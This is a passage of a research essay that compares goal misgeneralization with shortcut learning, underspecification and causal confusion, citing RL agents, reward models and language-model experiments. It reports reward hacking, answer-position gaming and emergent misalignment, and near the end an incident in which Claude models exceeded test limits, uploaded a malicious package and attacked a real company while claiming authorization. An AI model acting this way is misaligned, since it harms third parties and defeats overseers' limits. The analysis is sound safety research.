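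This remedy would transfer only partly to CoinRun. If an imitator relies on the brake light, its mistake becomes visible when it drives, because its own failure to brake keeps the light off. A policy that ignores the coin earns full reward in every ordinary level, so running it there doesn't reveal the mistake. Someone would have to move the coin and provide the reward for reaching it. Causal confusion in its original sense therefore differs from goal misgeneralization in that acting in the normal environment produces the evidence needed to correct the confusion.

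### Feedback from a language model

Researchers have also designed remedies specifically for goal misgeneralization. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo to supervise an agent in the cheese maze. They paused training two-thirds of the way through, gave the model 300 recorded runs, and asked how the setup might fail. In 80 percent of queries, its output identified the problem that the cheese could not be distinguished from its location.

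They then put the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, recorded 158 runs, and had the model compare 1,800 pairs of them. The model tended to choose whichever run came second, so they showed it each pair in both orders. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it instead of the original reward for the rest of training, which took place in the original mazes.

This improved test performance for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training, and performance matched the standard agent's for three others. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, because a reward that correctly favors the cheese then also favors the corner.

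The language model identified the ambiguity, but the agent still needed mazes that exposed it. Nait El Barj and Sautory acknowledge that training directly on more varied mazes would be the straightforward solution. They designed their method for cases where developers can't do that or have no reward for the new mazes.

### Detecting trouble and asking for help

Another approach is to have an agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. This depends on out-of-distribution detection, or recognizing inputs that differ from the training data. Trinh and colleagues tested the approach in CoinRun by letting an ordinary agent consult a second agent that had trained with randomly placed coins.

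Five of the methods Trinh and colleagues tested asked for help when the agent seemed unsure what to do, for example when its most probable action still had a low probability. With all five, the agent collected more coins than it did without help. But it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep-SVDD, a more sophisticated detector that learns what normal inputs look like and scores how far new ones depart from them. They applied it to the screen image and to the agent's internal features.

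Asking for help at random moments worked better than all five uncertainty methods and about as well as Deep-SVDD. In follow-up experiments on CoinRun and the maze, the sophisticated detectors did worse than the simple rule of asking for help after spending a while on a level without solving it.

To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two help-seeking policies directly on the test levels. The policy given the screen asked for help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the original agent's internal features asked 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it, and had learned to ask near ledges instead. The agent's features apparently contained no information about the coin for a detector to use.

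The same weakness limits theoretical guarantees. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves guarantees for an agent that can consult a mentor, assuming that an action the mentor calls safe in one state is probably safe in similar states. The agent must be able to measure how far its current state is from those it has already asked about. If the features it uses to do this omit the coin, the agent will treat a level with a moved coin as familiar.

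A capability failure may be easier to detect than a wrong goal. An agent whose view is upside down receives images unlike any it trained on, whereas one that runs past a coin is in an almost ordinary level and may be confident about what to do next. Shortcuts are hard to detect for the same reason, since image classifiers also give wrong answers with high confidence. Ease of detection therefore separates goal misgeneralization from capability failures but not from shortcut learning.

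Another way to detect problems is to use a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policies are decision trees, which choose actions through a series of simple tests. Its case study uses a grid where the goal is always in the top right corner during training. If none of a tree's tests depends on where the goal is, a reader can tell that the agent isn't looking for it. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest checking which part of an image each head relies on, so inspection also suits both kinds of failure.

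### Training against the worst case

If distinguishing levels are rare, training can search for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an adversary, a separate process that selects training levels where the agent has high regret. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. They aimed to minimize the worst-case regret, an objective called minimax expected regret.

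When 1 percent of levels are distinguishing, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If the adversary selects only those levels, the loss can rise to 1.

The researchers prove that this objective prevents goal misgeneralization if training comes close enough to achieving it. An ideal policy that can see the whole level has zero regret everywhere, so a policy within ε of that ideal has regret of at most ε on every level, however often each level appears after deployment. The guarantee covers only the levels the adversary can choose from, and it holds only if the reward is correct in all of them.

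Practical methods only approximate this. One, prioritized level replay, stores high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also randomly edits the stored levels. In the corner maze, every regret-based method generalized correctly with 1 percent distinguishing levels, while standard training needed about 10 percent. When ACCEL used exact regrets, calculated by solving each level, it was robust in all three games even at 0.001 percent. With no distinguishing levels at all, it could still succeed if its edits could create some.

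Exact regrets are rarely available, so the methods usually estimate the best possible reward on a level from the best result seen there so far. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, where agents seldom do well by chance on levels with few chests. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than standard training.

Earlier researchers promoted regret-based training as a way to train agents more efficiently and make their skills more robust. It wasn't invented to prevent wrong goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that research on spurious correlations in supervised learning makes a similar assumption that reliable feedback is available in the rare cases. The method's success is therefore not evidence that wrong goals need their own remedy.

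### Whether greater capability makes the failure worse

If wrong goals are a distinct kind of failure, some improvements in capability should make them more harmful, as Ngo and colleagues argue for a planner with a biased reward model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat this warning, but their experiments don't test it. Longer training helped slightly in those experiments, which suggests the opposite, but longer training can improve an agent's goal as well as its skills.

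The closest example is Shah and colleagues' agent that chopped its trees to extinction. Most of the trees survived while the agent was still bad at chopping, so greater skill did lead to a worse outcome here. But the agent's tendency to chop changed along with its skill, and with further training it learned to limit its chopping.

Similarly, in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Keys and Chests experiments, biased regret estimates misdirected ACCEL, the more flexible adversary, even more than they misdirected simple replay. This illustrates how a stronger search can do more harm when it has the wrong target, although the search here was part of the training method, not the agent.

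Evidence from language models is mixed and mostly concerns other failures. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared larger and smaller models from the same families under pressure to meet performance targets. Some larger models gamed their targets more, but in the Qwen3.6 family the larger model was much safer. Gaming a target is closer to reward misspecification than to goal misgeneralization. Everitt and colleagues found no strong relationship between models' capabilities and how fully they used those capabilities toward a goal. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at carrying out a plan as a separate task, but no better than other models when they also had to make the plan.

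Hägele and colleagues found that as models in the Qwen3 family grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. They also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer. In the larger networks, inconsistent errors came to outweigh consistent ones. One would expect the opposite if scale mainly strengthened the pursuit of a wrong objective.

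None of these studies improved an agent's skills while holding its goal fixed. One direct test would be to give a corner-seeking maze agent a better route-finder, leave its target unchanged, and measure whether it earns less of the intended reward.

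## Whether the distinction holds for language models

Goal misgeneralization requires correct training feedback, but a language model gets several kinds of feedback. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large amount of text, then fine-tune it on example conversations. They often also use reinforcement learning to raise its score on a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answers and supply the reward instead. None of these signals captures everything developers want, and one can be correct in a case where another is wrong.

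### Gopher and InstructGPT

In the Gopher case, all the feedback is in the prompt, so anyone can read it. The prompt's examples fitted both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question, then answer". Given 6 + 2, which has no unknown variables, Gopher asked "What's 6?" and then worked out the sum correctly. Shah and colleagues note that the prompt also included a written instruction to give the value once all the variables were known.

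Gopher's habit is also a shortcut, and the examples left the rule underspecified. We would expect a needless question from either description. Calling the habit goal misgeneralization adds that the model should still be able to do the sum afterwards, which it could.

The InstructGPT case is harder because the feedback came from many people. GPT-3, the model it was built from, responded to a question about stealing from a grocery store by listing more questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT gave detailed advice, including switching bar codes. Fine-tuning had made the model better at answering questions, and it used that ability in a way its developers didn't want.

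Shah and colleagues suspect that most of the fine-tuning questions were harmless. If so, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" would have fitted the feedback equally well. But OpenAI had instructed raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers too. Shah and colleagues therefore list the case only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization.

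Suppose 60 percent of raters would have preferred the theft advice to a polite refusal. A reward based on the majority preference would be higher for the advice, and the error would come from the feedback. If only 40 percent would have preferred it, the same answer from the same model would be goal misgeneralization.

Later writers don't always distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses them under one heading and warns that fine-tuning may reward language model agents for appearing correct instead of completing the task. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this is specification gaming because the feedback is flawed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both problems if developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system also generalizes badly from it.

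### Experiments with a correct reward

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by controlling the feedback. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on a version in which the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn it by solving the problem or by choosing A.

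The models were then tested on 135 new problems with the right answers in random positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A about 99 percent of the time and got about 26 percent right, which is close to chance. When trained on shuffled answers instead, it got about 67 percent right. Llama 3.1-8B scored 31 percent instead of 82, while the larger Qwen models stayed accurate.

A score near chance might mean that training had destroyed the skill, so Mishra and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning. In one problem, a model correctly worked out a price difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, but chose option A, which was 3 dollars. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the right number but chose a wrong option on about 29 percent of the test problems, compared with 0.2 percent after training on shuffled answers. These cases made up roughly two-fifths of its failures, since it got about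 74 percent of the problems wrong. In the other failures, it may have lost some of its skill.

Mishra and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, but they also call the habit a shortcut and the reward underspecified. All three terms imply that a model might keep choosing A when the answers move. "Underspecification" also draws attention to differences across models and random seeds, and "goal misgeneralization" to whether the model kept its skill.

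The case still differs from CoinRun, where the agent used its skill at getting past obstacles to reach the wrong place. Choosing A takes no skill, and the model's correct arithmetic doesn't help it choose A. The case therefore fits Shah and colleagues' definition better than the reinforcement learning one.

The experiment also shows how easily one can infer the wrong goal from a model's answer. Mishra and colleagues asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84 percent of 50 samples when it was option A but never when it was option B, which reflects a preference for a position rather than for violence. After 200 further training steps on shuffled mathematics answers, it still chose killing 70 percent of the time when that was option A. The test used only one question, and the other models showed the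 effect much less or not at all.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat shortcut learning as a capability failure and contrast it with capable behavior that developers didn't intend. They fine-tuned a small model to respond under one of two names. As Alice, it answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and as Bob it did the reverse. The questions were the same apart from the label.

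They then rewarded the model for right answers to A-labeled questions only. Accuracy on those rose from 40 to 63 percent, while accuracy on B-labeled questions fell from 40 percent to zero because the model now almost always answered as Alice. If the model had lacked the ability to answer, practice on the same questions should have helped with both labels. The reward in this stage was correct, but they had deliberately taught the model to refuse during the earlier fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that correct rewards can select a bad policy that already exists, but it does not show how often ordinary training creates one.

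### Reward models that favor a phrase

Reward models often favor surface features such as length, confident wording or agreement with the user. *DynaCF* (2026) and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) call this shortcut learning. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) uses "underspecification" for a related problem, in which reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently in new conditions.

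In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested one such feature, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:". Using pairs of answers that people had already compared, they added the phrase to 80 percent of the preferred answers and 20 percent of the others. They trained reward models on these pairs, then tested them on pairs where the phrase appeared at random in 30 percent of the preferred answers and 30 percent of the others. A standard reward model picked the preferred answer 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for one trained and tested without the phrase.

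Yang and colleagues call the general problem reward hacking and give "goal misgeneralization" and "shortcut learning" as other names for it. The planted phrase didn't make the feedback wrong, since people had chosen between the answers before the researchers added it. But a reward model only scores answers, so the claim that it competently pursues a goal is as weak as the same claim about a classifier that detects snow. A language model trained to score highly on the reward model could pursue the goal of including the phrase, but the reward used to train it would then be wrong.

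"Underspecification" in D'Amour and colleagues' strict sense doesn't fit either. In 64 percent of the training pairs (0.8 × 0.8), only the preferred answer had the phrase, and in 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), only the other answer did. A rule that picked the answer with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right in 80 percent of pairs (64 + 32/2), compared with about 71 percent for the standard reward model using the content alone. The most accurate predictor on these data must therefore use the phrase, as the best skin-lesion classifier had to use the surgical ink.

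Comparing several reward models would therefore probably not expose the problem, because they would probably all rely on the phrase. Yang and colleagues instead built a reward model that separates features that should affect the reward from those that shouldn't. Its accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, from 72.3 to 70.6 percent. The training pairs didn't mark the phrase as irrelevant, so the improvement presumably comes from the inductive bias of the model's design.

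A preference for length is harder to classify than a preference for a planted phrase. On mathematics problems, the standard reward models that Yang and colleagues tested tended to favor shorter answers, while in other settings reward models favor overly long ones. If raters like long answers for their own sake, a reward model that favors length has learned their preferences correctly, and the flaw is in the feedback. If they like long answers only because those tend to be more complete, the reward model has learned a proxy. To tell which is true, developers would need people to compare answers of equal quality but different lengths.

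### Narrow training with broad effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, in some cases telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) classes both it and goal misgeneralization as kinds of "unintended misgeneralization".

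Whether the feedback was correct depends on the aim of the training. If the aim was a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful, every example was correct and the wider change is misgeneralization, but the examples were wrong if the aim was a helpful assistant. In another version of the experiment, the examples express harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these can also cause misalignment, which is harder to blame on the data.

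Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, count a change as emergent misalignment only if it appears outside the subject of the fine-tuning and isn't just a loss of capability. Goal misgeneralization also excludes mere loss of capability, but it requires correct feedback, which their definition does not. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways, so we can infer little about what a model has learned from the rate alone. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so it is unclear how much of the variation is due to chance.

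*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the fine-tuning data, which should weaken as questions become less like those data. Another popular explanation is that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona, in which case one might expect bad behavior on every subject. The researchers used the original model's internal activity to measure how far 822 questions were from the fine-tuning data, then scored the fine-tuned models' answers for evil content.

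Answers tended to be less evil the farther the question was from the data. The average rank correlation across 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer of each network, and both choices tend to make a correlation look stronger. But the pattern was almost absent in the original models and in models that were only prompted to act as an evil persona.

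The format of the data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as either advice or computer code, the advice produced more misalignment, with an average difference of 52.5 percent. Here the choice of explanation does affect the prediction. A general wrong goal suggests similar behavior across subjects and formats, while research on shortcuts gives a reason to check whether the model is responding to a surface feature of the examples.

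*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

The evidence on underspecification is limited. If many solutions fit the narrow data equally well, some should leave the model's other behavior unchanged. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning schedules on one model and dataset, and none improved the model's other behavior without raising training error. Such solutions may still exist, since changing the schedule explores only a few of the possible solutions.

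### Agents that went beyond their task

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, where a participant breaks into a practice system to find hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

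In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. If it believed this, it was mistaken about the facts and might not have wanted to attack a real system. Anthropic at first gave roughly this explanation, but later decided that it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs.

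Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79 percent of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only 1 percent of its actions. The model could therefore recognize evidence of real systems, but interpreted it differently during the task.

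Anthropic also edited the record just before the model committed to uploading the package, and let the model continue from there. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But the model acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of runs with or without this evidence, which is hard to explain if a mistaken belief was the only problem. When a message explicitly stated that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

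Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. When asked during the attack, it said 89 percent of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75 percent of the time that it was authorized to enter the system. It acted against the company in about 67 percent of runs when given further evidence that the company was real, compared with 69 percent without that evidence. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23 percent, and in those runs the model mostly just read information. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

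Compared with Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 therefore looks more like a system that falsely believed it had permission. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model may obey a prohibition without having previously believed the action was allowed. Opus 4.7 had also made little effort to find out whether it had permission, and when Anthropic asked who had authorized the attack, it always conceded that nobody had.

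Anthropic doesn't use any of the four terms. It describes the behavior as biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it found no goals beyond the assigned task. "Goal misgeneralization" could still apply if the models had learned to complete tasks even when that meant exceeding the limits their developers intended. "Shortcut learning" could apply if the models had learned to assume they were in a simulation because so much of their training took place in one. In that case, correcting the assumption should stop the attack. For Mythos 5, it did so only when the correction was unmistakable.

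A third possibility is that Mythos 5 tended to continue whatever it was already doing. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90 percent of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Neither a fixed goal nor a fixed belief would explain this drop.

Anthropic searched the training record for a cause but found no definite one. In some training tasks, the intended solution was unavailable or the rules weren't properly enforced, so the feedback may have rewarded behavior nobody wanted. But milder forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4 percent of training episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0 percent late in training, which suggests that the rewards weren't directly encouraging them.

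Anthropic had also left out some training tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. This suggests that gaps in the training contributed to the problem, as one would expect with goal misgeneralization, but it doesn't rule out that faulty rewards contributed too. Even a developer with access to the full training record couldn't establish whether the feedback had been correct.

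## How the literatures cite one another

Papers on language models often apply two or three of the four names to a single failure. Reference lists give some idea of how this overlap arose. They can show whether the researchers who introduced "goal misgeneralization" knew the older terms, and whether researchers who use the older terms have adopted the new one. The evidence is rough because authors leave out work they know and cite work they have barely read.

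### What the first papers on goal misgeneralization cite

Three papers established the idea, and the table shows which of the founding papers on the older terms each one cites.

| Paper | Shortcut learning (Geirhos and colleagues) | Underspecification (D'Amour and colleagues) | Causal confusion (de Haan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues, 2021 | No | No | No |
| Langosco and colleagues, 2022 | Twice | Once | No |
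| Shah and colleagues, 2022 | No | Yes | No |

The 2021 paper, which used the name "objective robustness", draws on related research. Koch and colleagues mention the familiar failure of classifiers to recognize cows on beaches, and say that models usually fail out of distribution because they learn spurious correlations. Their own distinction concerns how the model then behaves, whether it loses capability or pursues the wrong objective.

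They call existing research on robustness "largely complementary" to theirs because it offers explanations and possible remedies, while they classify the resulting failures. One remedy they mention is training a model to rely on relationships that hold across many environments, which could help it learn "the true causes leading to it receiving the reward". They thus describe both the failure and a remedy in causal terms, but they don't cite the paper that introduced causal confusion two years earlier.

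Koch and colleagues also came close to describing underspecification, but took the idea from inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who watches an expert often can't tell which of several rewards the expert is pursuing. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had separated two reasons for this. Some rewards differ only arithmetically, such as when one is double the other, and lead to the same behavior everywhere. Other rewards would lead to different behavior, but the observer has seen the expert only in environments where they lead to the same behavior. Watching the expert in other environments solves only the second problem. Koch and colleagues treated the CoinRun agent as an observer with this second problem, since the coin was always at the end of the level in training.

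Langosco and colleagues added the citations to shortcut learning and underspecification when they revised their paper and adopted the name "goal misgeneralization". They cite Geirhos and colleagues once to support the point that a proxy may be easier to learn than the intended objective, and once when they compare their agents with supervised models that take shortcuts. They cite D'Amour and colleagues for the underspecification that makes the failure possible. The team therefore knew of at least two of the three older ideas when it published the term.

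Personal contacts also link the literatures. David Krueger, who joined the goal misgeneralization team for the paper's revision, had already written a paper on out-of-distribution generalization with Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, the second author of the shortcut learning paper. The team also thanks Dan Hendrycks for comments on drafts. Hendrycks helped create a standard test of image classifiers on corrupted pictures. In 2021 the team had allowed that a better categorization might one day replace their distinction, but the revision kept the distinction and changed only its name.

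Shah and colleagues cite D'Amour and colleagues in a paragraph on robustness, as one of several descriptions of a general problem that includes goal misgeneralization as a special case. Their 57 references don't include the shortcut learning paper by Geirhos and colleagues. This is surprising because their appendix reinterprets failures of image classifiers, including the pneumonia classifier used in that paper. But Shah had advised the other team, whose paper cites the shortcut work twice, so the omission is only weak evidence that he didn't know about it.

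The absence of causal confusion from all three lists matters more. It is the only one of the older ideas that began with agents that act, and its main symptom, a policy that predicts well on held-out data but fails when it is in control, is close to what happened in CoinRun. One likely reason for the omission is that an imitator receives no reward, so it has no intended objective in the reinforcement learning sense to depart from. Lyle and colleagues applied the term "causal confusion" to online reinforcement learning only in 2021, in a workshop paper. Later researchers claimed that goal misgeneralization is a consequence of causal confusion, and the people who introduced the term "goal misgeneralization" did not respond to that claim in these papers.

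Peer reviews might show whether anyone questioned the idea's novelty at the time, but none seem to be public for either 2022 paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper by Langosco and colleagues, which suggests only that the reviewers didn't consider any such doubt decisive. The conference's entry for the paper lists robustness, safety and inverse reinforcement learning among its subjects.

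### How later papers connect the terms

The next table covers ten later works, six that discuss goal misgeneralization and four on causal confusion or flawed reward models. The sample is small and not random, so it shows some ways researchers connect the terms but not how often they do.

| Work | Connection |
|---|---|
| Dorn and colleagues, 2023 | Goal misgeneralization often stems from underspecification |
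| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025 | Underspecification often leads to a badly specified goal, a separate problem |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, 2025 | One sentence compares goal misgeneralization with shortcut learning |
| *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025 | A short section relates the split between goals and capabilities to agents that set themselves targets |
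| *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, 2026 | Goal misgeneralization is a "well-researched" robustness failure |
| Brown and Young, 2026 | The references include the founding papers on shortcut learning and causal confusion |
| Tien and colleagues, 2022 | A wrongly learned reward differs from goal misgeneralization, which assumes that the true reward is present in training |
| *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion*, 2024 | Causal confusion can produce goal misgeneralization |
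| *Factored Causal Representation Learning*, 2026 | Goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning are other names for reward hacking |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | None of the 60 references is a paper on goal misgeneralization |

Most of these connections take up a sentence or less. Tien and colleagues make the most careful comparison. They began with causal confusion and had to decide whether their spinning robot was a case of goal misgeneralization, the newer idea. Researchers who start from goal misgeneralization seldom have to decide this, because they can build an environment where the reward is correct and the agent fails anyway.

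Brief mentions can also contradict each other. Dorn and colleagues say that underspecification leads to goal misgeneralization, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* associates underspecification with misspecified goals. The word probably has a different meaning in each work. A goal is underspecified if its description leaves out something people care about, whereas D'Amour and colleagues apply the term to a training pipeline. In CoinRun, for example, the pipeline is underspecified but the goal is not.

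According to the same work, reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that supplies its reward, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Whether it fits the reinforcement learning definition depends on how one counts reward. An agent that tampers successfully receives a lot of reward, but an intact process might have given it little for the same behavior.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* gives the usual definition of goal misgeneralization, but its example, an agent that "gets stuck" when the goal or the lava moves, fits that definition poorly. If the agent is stuck because it no longer acts sensibly, Langosco and colleagues would call that capability misgeneralization. If it is stuck in the corner where the goal used to be, it resembles the CoinRun agent jumping against the end wall. Researchers outside alignment now use the term, but they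 do not always include the condition that distinguishes goal misgeneralization from ordinary robustness failures.

Brown and Young make more use of older research. They cite studies of convolutional networks to explain why their agents prefer shape. They also compare the way old values held back new ones to gradient starvation, in which features that already dominate a network's answers suppress the learning of others. Koch and colleagues had already cited the main paper on gradient starvation in 2021, so the alignment literature drew from the beginning on some research into how networks choose between features.

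Guo and colleagues cite none of the founding papers on shortcut learning, underspecification or goal misgeneralization, although they cite a robotics paper with "shortcut learning" in its title. These omissions don't mean much, because the reinforcement learning definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't apply to their robots, which imitate people and receive no reward.

### Naming disputes within machine learning

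Mainstream researchers also disagree about names. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes that researchers generally use "shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behavior" informally, and proposes a taxonomy to unify them. As early as 2020, D'Amour and colleagues cited the shortcut learning paper published that year and described shortcuts as a possible symptom of underspecification.

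In one of its disagreements with earlier work, the paper argues that the most formal existing definition of a spurious correlation misses some cases, because a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. The correlation between the coin and the end wall in CoinRun is an example.

Guo and colleagues report that many imitation learning researchers encountered causal confusion without calling it that. Some studied the "inertia problem", in which a driving model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Others studied the "copycat problem", in which a policy that sees past observations learns to repeat its last action. Researchers developed a separate fix for each problem, and according to Guo and colleagues, nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another instance of causal confusion. The general remedy, querying an expert during operation, is expensive.

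They also mention one earlier paper, *Feedback in Imitation Learning* by Spencer and colleagues, which rejected the name and attributed the problem to covariate shift driven by feedback. De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy often drifts into unfamiliar situations because it has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues reverse this order, arguing that relying on the previous action is just a visible form of that drift.

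Having found no hidden confounder in the 2019 experiments, Spencer and colleagues blame limited data or models that can't represent the expert's policy. They divide imitation problems into three regimes by what it takes to fix them:

- **Easy.** The model can represent the expert's policy, so collecting more data is enough.
- **Hard.** The model can't represent it, and the expert never visits some of the states the model will reach. Someone has to ask the expert what to do there.
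- **Goldilocks.** The model can't represent it, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. A simulator can then replace further questions to the expert.

Suppose a policy runs for T = 100 steps and errs on ε = 1 percent of the states the expert visits. In the hard regime, the worst-case bound for behavioral cloning is T²ε = 100 errors, so every step could be wrong. In the Goldilocks regime, if no state is more than C = 5 times as common for the policy as for the expert, the bound is TCε = 5 errors. Spencer and colleagues' method runs the policy in a simulator to see which states it reaches, then corrects the training for how these differ from the expert's. This lowers the bound to the order of Tε, or about 1 error.

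The choice of name affects what people try. Researchers who diagnose causal confusion look for inputs the policy should ignore, while those who diagnose covariate shift keep all the inputs and change how much each example counts. Spencer and colleagues object that the 2019 method still requires an expert to step in. They also found that plain behavioral cloning did very well on commonly used benchmarks, and concluded that these benchmarks were too easy to show the compounding errors that occur in real robots.

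Spencer and colleagues' explanation even fits the case that Guo and colleagues call causal confusion. In a simulated test of placing a thermal pad, a robot model succeeded 57.5 percent of the time by itself and 95.0 percent with a small correcting network. When the correcting network also received the model's intended action, success fell to 40.0 percent. The extra input turns the task into behavioral cloning, so by Spencer and colleagues' reasoning, a large enough network with enough data would have learned it.

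*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) treats hidden confounding and covariate shift as separate problems with different remedies. Methods that correct for covariate shift assume that only the frequency of observations changes and that the right action for a given observation stays the same, an assumption that a hidden confounder can break.

In a hypothetical example, a driver hears a traffic report each morning, but a model trained on recordings of the driver's choices receives only the weather as input. In the recordings, the report warned of a highway jam on 80 percent of rainy mornings, and the driver took a back road on those days. The model learns to favor the back road in the rain. The city then widens the highway, and jams fall to 20 percent of rainy mornings. Rain is as common as before, so there is no covariate shift, and giving the recorded rainy mornings more weight would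 still train the model to favor the back road in the rain.

The paper constructs a route-choice problem of this kind with a single decision, so that errors cannot compound, and proves that methods for covariate shift do not help. Before the hidden conditions change, the confounded policies score 0.721 and 0.688 against the expert's 0.750, a gap small enough to be mistaken for evaluation noise. Spencer and colleagues had conceded that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data, so the result supports their distinction but also shows a limit of their remedy. To choose between the remedies, developers have to know whether the expert used information that the model never receives, which they can't learn from an i.i.d. test.
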